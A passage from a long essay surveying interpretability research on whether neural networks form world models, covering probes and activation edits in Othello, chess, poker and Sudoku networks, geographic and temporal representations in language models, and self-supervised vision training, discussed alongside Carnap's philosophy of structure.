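They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. The best linear probe was wrong 20.4 per cent of the time on the trained network and 26.7 per cent on an untrained one, so training seemed to have added little. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time on the trained network but more than 25 per cent on the untrained one, so the hidden layer alone can't explain the low error on the trained network.

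To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted an activation in small steps until the probe's output changed to a different disc on one square. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers also take in information from earlier moves and can restore the original disc, so they repeated the edit in those layers. If the altered board allowed eight legal moves, they compared these with the network's top eight and counted both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that legal play can never produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06, which stored associations between familiar positions and moves could hardly explain.

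### Mine or yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially non-linear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this result came from the choice of labels. A linear probe reached 99.6 per cent accuracy when they labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, but only 75 per cent when they labelled it black or white.

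A little arithmetic explains why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The colour of the disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

colour = m × t.

A linear probe can compute a weighted sum of m and t, but not their product. If a network stores m and t separately, only a non-linear probe can extract colour, even though the network contains all the information needed to determine it. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads, separate parts of the attention mechanism, that attend only to every other move, some to the current player's moves and others to the opponent's.

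Edits also became simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" at that square to the activations, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They also erased discs by adding the direction for "empty", which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

The new labels reflect the rules of the game, even though they were chosen after the old ones had failed. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, and black and white matter only because they indicate this. The edits then tested the new labels and could have shown them to be wrong. This test matters because choosing labels after a failure may look like fitting the question to the answer, and Nanda and colleagues themselves warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

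In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how much of the probes' success depends on flips. A baseline that used only who had placed each disc and when, ignoring flips, got 80 per cent of squares right. A linear probe for black and white got only 74 per cent, so its result provides no evidence that the network tracks flips. When discs were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead, the linear probe got 99 per cent and the baseline 81 per cent, so the probe closed 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

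The finding holds for more than one network design. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, could read the board linearly even from a one-layer network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features.

All these linear probes treat the board as 192 separate directions, three for each of its 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for structure shared across these directions. Their probe has one vector r for each square and one vector f for each of the three states a square can be in, so all squares share the same three state vectors. It turns the activation into a matrix B and gives each combination of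 square and state the score rᵀBf. The probe reached 99 per cent accuracy with little more than half as many parameters as the separate probes. Edits based on it left almost no errors, although Lee and colleagues tried many strengths for each edit, which makes a low error count easier to reach.

The vectors for the 64 squares formed a saddle-shaped surface that showed the board's rows and columns, although this probe had no information about which squares were neighbours. The layout may not come only from the rules of the game. Li and colleagues had found a similar grid in the weights of their own probes, and a jumbled version of it even for an untrained network. They suggested that the grid might reflect correlations between neighbouring squares. If neighbours often hold discs of the same player, probes trained to recognise those discs will tend to have similar weights. Some of the grid would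 then come from similarity, as in Carnap's first route to objects, and from labels the researchers supplied.

### Chess, poker and Sudoku

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks on 16 million human chess games, written as text and read one character at a time. Linear probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with about 75 per cent for untrained networks. Karvonen then edited the larger network's activations to delete a piece it was about to move. The edit raised the share of its moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5 to 92 per cent. The unedited network's score was low mainly because it kept moving the missing piece. The edit also made the network's record of other pawns less distinct.

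Networks trained on transcripts of human chess games also represent the players' skill, which helps to predict moves but isn't visible on the board. A probe on a trained network distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent for an untrained network. Adding a "high skill" direction to the larger network's activations raised its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent in games that started with 20 random moves.

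In poker, the moves don't determine the full state of the game, because players can't see each other's cards. For *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than two million computer-generated hands. A linear probe identified the type of hand a player held, such as a pair, with about 80 per cent accuracy, and a non-linear one with about 98 per cent. Estimates of the player's chance of winning correlated at 0.59 with the chances found by simulation. This is weaker evidence than the results for Othello and chess. The type of hand follows directly from cards in the input, so the non-linear probe might largely be computing it rather than finding it in the network. Kamel and colleagues also made no edits to test whether the network uses the type of hand or the chance of winning.

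The items in a world model of Sudoku could be individual cells, or the rows, columns and boxes that contain them. Each row, column and 3 × 3 box of a 9 × 9 grid must contain every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a network on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles, and it completed 97.5 per cent of new grids correctly. Linear probes for the digit in each cell were never more than about 80 per cent accurate. But probes for whether a digit was present in a given row, column or box were perfectly accurate in the middle layers.

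This is a useful way to store the grid because the rules allow a digit in an empty cell if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box, and a weighted sum can combine these three facts. The same facts don't determine what a filled cell contains, since a cell's row, column and box can all include a 7 while the cell itself is empty. When Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the activations to indicate that a digit was already in all three groups, the network's top choice changed in 99 per cent of cases.

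The clearest units in the Sudoku network's activations are the 27 rows, columns and boxes on which the rules act, even though a person sees 81 cells and the network's input lists digits cell by cell. This fits Carnap's second route to objects (structure alone) better than his first (sensory similarity), because these units are defined by their role in a pattern of constraints. The network may still store cell contents in a non-linear form, and it can look them up in the input.

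### The same moves under different rules

In ordinary Othello, each list of moves leads to only one board, so it is hard to tell whether a network tracks the board or only summarizes the moves. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla and colleagues separated the two by training networks on equal mixtures of two games with different rules, so that the same moves could lead to two different boards. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line. In another, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, the game starts from a different arrangement, and a player may move next to any of their own discs.

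Probes trained on one game could edit the network's representation of the board in a second game almost as well as probes trained on the second game. The probes' directions for ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means identical). For Othello and DelFlank the similarity was only about 0.67, but the edits still worked. These edits are a demanding test because they apply the probe's directions unchanged to a game with different rules.

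Many lists of moves are legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip. On such lists, the network's fourth and fifth layers computed where the two boards would differ and which game was more likely. Among moves that only one of the games allowed, the network normally gave 48 per cent of the probability to those legal in Othello. By editing the activations, Chawla and colleagues could raise this share to 68 per cent or reduce it to 1 per cent without changing the list of moves.

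When a list of moves was legal in both games, the network sometimes kept only the more likely board. Random DelFlank games very rarely remain legal in ordinary Othello beyond about 12 moves, so a longer list that is legal in both games is much more likely, given the training data, to come from Othello. On these longer lists, probes recovered the Othello board with about 99 per cent accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67 per cent.

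### A board built from local rules

The network may work out the board in a much less orderly way than a person would. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) describes units that act as separate rules for small parts of the board. When a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one unit shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. Other units respond mainly to the number of moves played, which is useful because some squares, such as the corners, are never available at the start.

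There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. Units in three of the later layers detected about three-quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the network has a collection of independent rules rather than a single compact method, but they could not rule out a compact method.

Readers who commented on the article questioned whether a better method was available. An ordinary program updates the board one move at a time, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers to process up to 60 moves. It also can't update the finished board from the previous move, because that board is complete only in a late layer, which the earlier layers at the next move can't access. Many small checks running in parallel may be a good method for such a network.

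Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for these rules automatically with decision trees, which predict a unit's activity from a few yes-or-no questions about the board. Short trees described 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer well. If a set of units detects the diagonal that makes a move legal, switching them off should make the move less probable when it depends on that diagonal, but not when it depends on a row, for example. In tests on the 48 squares outside the centre, the probability fell to less than 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the targeted cases and 0.76 per cent of the others. The tenfold difference supports the descriptions, but the low success rate suggests that the network has other ways of finding the same moves.

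Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of this. From about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. By then few squares are empty and many of them are legal, so simpler clues may be enough. The network still used its board representation at this stage, since editing it reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also notes evidence that this representation is fragile when different boards allow the same next moves, because training on the next move gives the network the least reason to distinguish them.

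A network that uses local rules can still have a world model, because the term refers to the state the network keeps, not how it computes that state. But local rules are evidence against the stronger claim that the network has learned the rules of Othello as a person would state them. A person needs only one rule about trapped lines for the whole board, whereas these units are tied to particular squares.

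In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied what happens in the network when a game includes one of three kinds of illegal move: moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and tell the three kinds apart. A second method, which needed no labels, compared how far the activation shifted from move to move before and after a given move. An illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These results are only correlations, since Cao and colleagues did not test whether editing the activations could make the network break a rule. The total probability of illegal moves also rose to 7.1 per cent near the end of the game, so counting only the network's top choice makes it look more reliable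 than it is.

### Which square is D3?

Suppose the white discs start on D4 and E5 and the black discs on D5 and E4. Black can then begin on D3, C4, F5 or E6. Four of the board's eight symmetries, including the one that moves nothing, leave this position unchanged.

| Symmetry | White discs | Black discs | D3 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| No movement | Stay in place | Stay in place | D3 |
| Half-turn | Change places | Change places | E6 |
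| Reflection in the diagonal through the white discs | Stay in place | Change places | C4 |
| Reflection in the diagonal through the black discs | Change places | Stay in place | F5 |

The other four symmetries, such as a quarter-turn, put black discs where the white ones were. This changes the position, because black always moves first.

The four opening moves therefore have the same place in the pattern. Replacing every move in a legal game with its partner under a half-turn gives another legal game, and random play produces both with equal probability. In 20 million games, one opening will by chance occur a few thousand more times than another, but this difference doesn't indicate which opening is D3.

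Suppose a researcher misread every token as the square a half-turn away. Every board computed from the games would be rotated, but every move would still be legal. The probe for D3 would become an equally accurate probe for E6. Edits would work just as well, because the rules are the same on the rotated board. The network has different activations for the two squares, but neither its training data nor these experiments determine which activations represent D3 and which represent E6.

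We choose which move token stands for which square. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats this assignment as a convention that connects the network to the game. Li and colleagues used a different opening from the one above. Their first moves are C5, D6, E3 and F4, the mirror image of D3, C4, F5 and E6, but their results don't depend on this choice.

The ambiguity is limited, however. The corner A1 is interchangeable with H8 but not with A8, because A1 and H8 lie on the diagonal with the white opening discs, while A8 lies on the diagonal with the black ones. The dataset from which Li and colleagues removed one opening move has no symmetry, because we can distinguish the missing move from the other three and identify each of those by its relation to the missing move and the opening discs.

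The opening position in chess has no such symmetry either. Reflecting it from left to right would swap the kings and queens. Turning it around would swap White and Black, and White always moves first. Each square therefore has a unique structural description, like a station with a unique place on Carnap's railway map. For example, the letter "e" in a transcript must stand for the column where both kings start. But the transcripts don't show whether that column is to the left or right of the queens, because a mirror-image chess set with mirrored letters would produce the same transcripts.

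*MetaOthello* includes a direct test of how much the tokens themselves matter. Chawla and colleagues mixed ordinary Othello with a copy of the game that had scrambled tokens. The probe directions for the two versions initially had a similarity of only 0.03. Rotating one set to fit the other raised this to 0.98, while the same procedure with shuffled directions reached only 0.68. The network evidently used the same arrangement for both versions. But the researchers found the rotation by pairing each square with its known counterpart, so here too they supplied the squares' identities.

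### What the rules exclude

By Newman's argument, any 60 tokens can be arranged like the 60 playable squares of an Othello board under some relation. But the claim about the training games is about a specific relation, legal play, which the rules of Othello defined before anyone trained a network.

Only four tokens ever come first in these games. If we assign the tokens to squares at random, the chance that these four land on the four opening squares is one in 487,635. Later moves exclude most of the remaining assignments. The half-turn and the two reflections remain possible because they preserve the rules, which a typical scrambling does not. The data therefore show far more than the number of squares, even though they don't determine the squares' names.

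This result is about the data, and the edits extend it to the network. Nanda and colleagues' edits add a single direction for each square and state, which leaves much less freedom than the translations that let untrained networks pass intervention tests. The probes learned these directions from boards alone, without information about how the network would respond to an edit. The rules of the game then determined which moves should become more or less probable, and the network's predictions could have failed to match.

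To map this pattern of effects in more detail, Li and colleagues changed the network's record of each square in turn and measured how much the probability of a given move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always exactly those that made the move legal. The rules determine which squares a move depends on, and the experiment separately measured how each edit affected the move's probability, so neither was defined to fit the other. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also had large effects, as one would expect if it had learned from players who consider the whole board when choosing a move.

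## Where do a language model's maps and timelines come from?

The rules of Othello determine which board a list of moves leads to, but no such rules connect a text with the places and dates it mentions. A map inside a language model therefore needs a different explanation. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2 and the smaller Pythia. They trained only the probes; the models had already learned from ordinary text.

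Gurnee and Tegmark ran news headlines and the names of places, people and works through each model, and saved the activation at the last token of each name or headline. They then trained linear probes on these activations to predict either latitude and longitude or a date. The table gives the results for the largest Llama-2 model on names not used to train the probes. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

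| Dataset | Number of items | Example | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | Caspian Sea | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Fenway Park | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Borden Avenue Bridge | 0.359 |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | Cleopatra | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books, by release date | 31,321 | Stephen King's *It* | 0.885 |
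| News headlines, by publication date | 28,389 | A report on the Hajj | 0.746 |

Probes with a hidden layer did little better than linear ones (0.926 for the world). Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and it was higher in larger models. Asking the model for a place's coordinates made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the probes much less accurate.

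Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a model could produce these results without a map. If it had a separate yes-or-no feature for each country, a probe could give each feature a weight equal to that country's latitude, and the geometry would be in the probe rather than the model. To test this, they trained probes without any places from one country, then used them to predict where those places were. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised this error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence for a map, since features for larger regions could have the same effect.

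They also found single units that respond to place or time. One unit in the smallest Llama-2 model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed this unit at different values during a prompt such as "was written in 19", the model's prediction of the decade changed. Switching off a unit that responds to place worsened the model's predictions most in phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in", where the next word was "Europe". The model evidently uses these units, but a unit that helps it predict "Europe" could just as easily represent the region a place belongs to as its position.

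### Maps from word counts

Researchers had extracted rough maps from text before large language models existed. In *Representing spatial structure through maps and language*, Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh showed in 2012 that the longitude and latitude of cities in Middle-earth can be predicted from how often their names occur together in J. R. R. Tolkien's novels. They also asked people to estimate where the cities were. People who had read the novels and people who had memorised a map gave very similar answers, but the co-occurrence counts predicted the readers' answers better than the map learners'. Because nobody can visit Middle-earth, the example shows that text alone can contain the layout of a map.

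In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on static word vectors to see how much of their result he could reproduce. Static word vectors give each word one fixed list of numbers, learned from the words that occur near it. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, so no network processed the name. Probes on these averages gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 for the smallest Llama-2 model.

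In the vectors, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and the names of western places are closer to words such as "ucla" and "purdue". These words indicate longitude indirectly, because each is more common in writing about some parts of the world than others.

Averaging words can't tell apart two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also tried vectors learned separately for each Wikipedia article. These reached 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, while Llama-2 reached about 0.89 and 0.82 on the same items. The comparison somewhat favours the article vectors, because they start with the right article, whereas the language model has to infer which place a name refers to. Llama-2 still located places much more precisely, with a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km for the article vectors.

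R² is a poor measure of whether a model has a map, since always guessing the centre of the correct country would score at least 0.96. Within countries, the Llama-2 probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude. For one set of word vectors, both correlations were about 0.06. The probe therefore mostly recovered which country a place is in.

However, Barenholtz also removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear map could predict from a place's country. A new probe trained on the remainder ordered places within their countries better than the original had, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. When he also removed what the word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. The activations therefore contain more geographic detail than a place's country, and simple word averages don't account for most of it,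 though a richer record of which words occur together might. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as still unsettled whether models have surface associations or a coherent spatial organisation.

### Why months form a circle and years a line

Word counts can explain the shape of a map or timeline as well as its presence. Within many language models, the twelve months lie roughly on a circle and the years of history along a curved line. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive both shapes from a symmetry in the text. They begin with a table that gives each pair of words i and j the score

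M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

where Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur near each other and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would do so by chance. The score is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict.

Some of the same researchers had shown in 2025 that simple word-vector models approximately learn the strongest patterns in this table. Each pattern is an eigenvector, a list of numbers, one per word, and multiplying it by the table only rescales it. Each pattern gives every word one coordinate, and patterns with larger scale factors spread the words further apart.

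Four seasons with invented scores are enough to show how this produces a circle.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Spring | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Summer | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

Multiplying the table by the list (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 for winter, 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 for spring, −1.4 for summer and 0 for autumn. The result is 1.4 times the original list, so the list is a pattern of the table. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) is also a pattern, with the same scale factor. If we use these two lists as coordinates, winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although the table contains only scores for pairs of words.

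Two patterns remain. The list (1, −1, 1, −1) has a scale factor of only 0.2. It slightly raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. The list (1, 1, 1, 1) moves all the seasons together, so it doesn't change the shape.

The circle appears because the scores depend only on how far apart two seasons are. Moving every season on by one leaves the table unchanged, and the patterns of any table with this symmetry are waves. For twelve months, numbered m = 0 to 11, the coordinates come in pairs,

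cos(2πkm/12) and sin(2πkm/12),

where k is the number of cycles per year. If scores fall off smoothly with distance, the wave with one cycle has the largest scale factor, and it forms the main circle.

Years don't wrap around, so their waves have to fit between two ends. For example, three successive periods might each score 1 with themselves, 0.5 with their neighbours, and 0.25 between the first and last. Once we subtract the average position, the strongest pattern is (−1, 0, 1), which puts the periods in order. The next is (1, −2, 1), which bends the line. With more periods, faster waves add ripples. A weighted sum of enough waves comes close to a straight line, which is why a linear probe can recover a year from them.

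Real text fits this account fairly well. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, counted months in 17 million words of Wikipedia. Replacing the score for each pair of months with the average for all pairs equally far apart preserved 87 per cent of the variation. The average cosine similarity between the predicted positions and those of the word vectors was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the months. They also extended the theory to other symmetries. If the scores for stars and constellations depend only on the angle between them in the sky, the vectors should form a sphere with finer waves on it. Word counts from just four old astronomy books placed these objects roughly where they belong, with a cosine similarity of 0.55. The activations of five out of seven language models had the same series of waves.

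When Karkada and colleagues removed all the counts of months occurring with other months, the months' vectors still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words vary with the season. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. By contrast, Jones reports in *Reconstructing Maps from Text* that direct co-occurrence was necessary in an experiment that controlled which words appeared together. The controlled text may lack the thousands of other words that carry the same information in ordinary language.

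The proofs cover only simple word-vector models. Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes in large language models but have not derived those shapes from how the models learn. The training task can also change the geometry. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), networks trained on distances between cities arranged them in thread-like shapes, while networks trained on compass directions arranged the same cities in clusters.

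The derivation also helps interpret another of Barenholtz's tests, in which he trained probes without a whole continent and then tested them on it. With every kind of vector, the probes did worse than guessing the average of all the true coordinates for each place on that continent. For the Americas, Llama-2's median error in longitude was about 150 degrees. This failure counts against a map with straight axes more than against a map of any kind. If a model stores positions as waves, a weighted sum that approximates a straight line over Europe, Africa and Asia may be far off outside them.

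### Similarity that turns into position

In these models, similarity of context has the same role as Carnap's remembered similarity. A model learns where January comes in the year, without being told, because "January" appears in much the same contexts as "December" and "February".

Quasi-analysis could also arrange the months in a ring. Suppose two months count as similar if they are the same or adjacent. The similarity circles are then the twelve pairs of neighbouring months. Each pair shares one month with the pair before it and one with the pair after it, so the pairs form a ring. The word-vector method uses degrees of similarity, so it gives distances as well as an order.

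Another relation with the same pattern could replace similarity here. If the scores in the table of seasons came from ticket sales or temperatures, the same numbers would produce the same circle. The model starts from similarity but derives a position in a structure from it, so Carnap's two routes to objects are less distinct for text.

It doesn't disappear completely, because the table records a given relation: how often words occur together in the text. If the scores had lacked the symmetry, there would have been no circle. But this relation holds only between words. January follows December in the calendar, and this fact helps explain the counts but doesn't appear in the table. Some philosophers and researchers argue that the model represents only the text.

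### Counting on the calendar

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles for days and months in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They split the activations into many parts, few of which are active at once, and grouped the parts that point in similar directions. They then tested whether models use these circles by giving them problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

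| Model | Days correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't solve the problems, so a model may have a circle that it can't use to solve them.

For the other two models, Engels and colleagues trained a probe that maps the activation for the starting day to a point on a circle. They moved this point to where another day should be and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the problems. Moving the point from Monday to Thursday, for example, should make the model count from Thursday. In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a problem about Thursday. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the results suggested that Mistral uses the angle to identify the day.

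*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds days and months as ordinary numbers, rather than by turning the circle through a fraction of a full rotation, such as two-sevenths for two days. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February.

The evidence comes from copying activations between problems. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the activation that held the answer to "6 + 8 =" and copied it into a problem about months. The model usually answered "February". They also copied the corresponding part from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem. In more than 60 per cent of cases, the model gave the expected sum, in this example 14, or that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. The model therefore still distinguishes 14 from 2 at this stage, although both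 lead to February. If it represented the answer as a position on a twelve-month circle, 14 and 2 would have the same position.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition of months to 28 units in one layer. The model uses the same units for days, hours and ordinary sums. It represents numbers on separate circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal arithmetic. The circle for the resulting month or day appears several layers after the addition.

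The two studies are compatible, although they examined different models. Engels and colleagues showed that the circle carries information about the starting day or month, which the model needs however it counts. Their intervention doesn't show that the model counts by moving around the circle. Showing that would require examining the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

### Which month is January?

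Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle have 24 symmetries, because one can rotate the circle by any number of months and also reverse its direction. If the scores depended only on the distance between months, they wouldn't distinguish January from July, or forwards from backwards. Storan and colleagues prove that choosing a different month as the starting point doesn't change the result. The probe that Engels and colleagues used doesn't show whether structure alone identifies each day or month, because they trained it with the names already attached to points on the circle.

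Seasonal words break the tie only because they also have different connections to words outside the calendar. "Ski" goes with mountains, for instance, and "beach" with the sea. Without such connections, if every season had the same number of seasonal words, related to each other in the same way, rotating the whole arrangement by six months would move "December" to "June" and "ski" to "beach" but leave the pattern unchanged.

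The spelling of "May" also helps, because it is a common verb as well as a month and so occurs in contexts where no other month does. Storan and colleagues separated the two uses before they counted, and Karkada and colleagues left May out of some of their tests. In uncorrected text, the verb distinguishes May from the other months. This leaves only two of the circle's 24 symmetries, the identity and the reflection through May and November, which swaps pairs such as April and June.

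Numbers remove the last ambiguity, which is where the cycle of months starts and which way it runs. Llama treats August as 8, so January is the month that goes with 1, and February comes after it because 2 comes after 1. The model's mistakes also reflect the order of the numbers. On problems of up to one full cycle, most of its errors occur when the answer has to pass the end of the cycle, as in "two months after December". A perfect circle would not explain this pattern, because December would be no different from any other month.

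Carnap distinguished two stations with the same place on the railway map in this way, adding further relations until they differed. But the choice of relations matters. In text written entirely in the southern hemisphere, "beach" would be associated with January instead of July, but January would still be numbered first. "The month in the middle of the skiing season" and "the first month" would then no longer describe the same month.

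### Do models use their maps?

Experiments on time provide the clearest evidence that a model sometimes uses distances or directions, which it doesn't need just to identify the month or place an activation stands for. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) reports that moving a person's activation along a "birth year" direction makes the model state an earlier or later year, depending on the size and direction of the change. The order of the answers follows the order of the edits, which is more informative than if the edits simply made the answers wrong.

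El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested questions about order, such as whether one person was born before another. Shifting the second person's activation along a birth-year direction changed Llama 3's answers much more often than a random shift did. The difference was smaller for questions about which of two places has the higher latitude. Even with the best prompt, the model answered only 56 per cent of the latitude questions correctly, compared with about 75 per cent for births and deaths, so it may have had little ability for the edit to disturb. They counted every changed answer, whether or not it changed in the expected direction, so this is weaker evidence than a shift in the year the model states would be.

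*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how well linear probes can read dates from different models with how well those models handle date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. The correlation was generally strongest for years and weaker for months and days, but it may exist only because better models do better on both measures.

*More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) reports that changing spatial representations in two smaller language models affected both their next-word predictions and their performance on a task that needs geographical information. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers changed a model's activation for a city so that the location a probe read from it was closer to the city's true coordinates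 or further from them. Moving the location further away made the model considerably worse at naming the city's country, while moving it closer helped only slightly. This suggests that the model uses something along those directions, but it doesn't show that the model uses distances, because naming a city's country doesn't require knowing how far that country is from any other.

Direction has been easier to test with objects described in a prompt than with real geography, and the evidence from those objects is better. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers edited activations to move an object left, right, above, below and so on. The model then named the intended direction in 74.3 per cent of cases. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) draws more cautious conclusions from such edits. Copying activations between problems in the middle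 layers changed the models' answers as expected, but probes recovered at most about 40 per cent of the variation in the spatial variables, and much less in the final layers. The study calls the representations "conditional, fragmented, and weakly integrated into decision-making".

A model may also contain an accurate map without using it to produce its answers. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines a network whose activations represent intersections in Manhattan. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of new intersections with an R² of 0.988, compared with 0.534 for an untrained network. But the study doesn't show that the network uses this map. Its evidence that spatial information affects the output comes from a separate "goal compass" signal.

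Distances would provide a stricter test of whether a model uses a world map. If it does, editing its activation for Tokyo to place the city a thousand kilometres farther north should change its estimates of the distances from Tokyo to Sydney, Seoul and Anchorage by different amounts, which we can calculate in advance. We wouldn't expect these changes from a model that had only learned a separate fact about each pair of cities.

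## What do models learn from sensory similarity?

A language model learns from similarities between contexts, since its input contains no colours or sounds. Vision networks trained on unlabelled photographs are closer to Carnap's starting point. Many are vision transformers, which cut an image into a grid of small square patches, turn each patch into a vector and add information about its position in the grid. They then process the patches much as a language model processes tokens.

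### Two views of one photograph

DINO, a training method from 2021, needs no labels. It makes several versions of a photograph by cropping different areas and altering the colours, and gives them to two copies of a network, called the student and the teacher. Each copy computes a summary vector for its version and turns it into probabilities for K categories, which have no names. If the teacher's probabilities are t₁ to t_K and the student's are s₁ to s_K, training adjusts the student to reduce

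−(t₁ log s₁ + … + t_K log s_K),

which is smallest when the two lists agree. The teacher's weights follow a slow average of the student's. Both copies could reach perfect agreement by giving every photograph the same list, so DINO also adjusts the teacher's outputs to keep them definite and to stop any one category from dominating.

Suppose one crop shows a dog's head and another its hind legs. The crops look quite different, so the network can give them similar codes only by computing something both suggest, such as the presence of a dog. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* that this encourages the network to learn features of whole objects, because these persist across views. Patches on the ear and the leg would then receive related vectors despite looking different.

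DINO treats two crops as alike because they come from the same photograph, and its designers decided that changes of crop and colour should not matter. Similarity is therefore not basic here, whereas for Carnap it was. *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?* (Lopes, 2023) raises an objection to an older type of vision network that goes back to the philosopher Edmund Husserl. Things are always alike in some respect, such as colour, and if we explain that respect by a further similarity, we need another respect for that similarity too, which leads to a regress. DINO's designers avoid the regress during training, because a network can learn to ignore changes of colour without having a concept of colour. But they do so by supplying a distinction between changes that matter and changes that don't, which the similarities alone don't provide.

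### Do patches of one object belong together?

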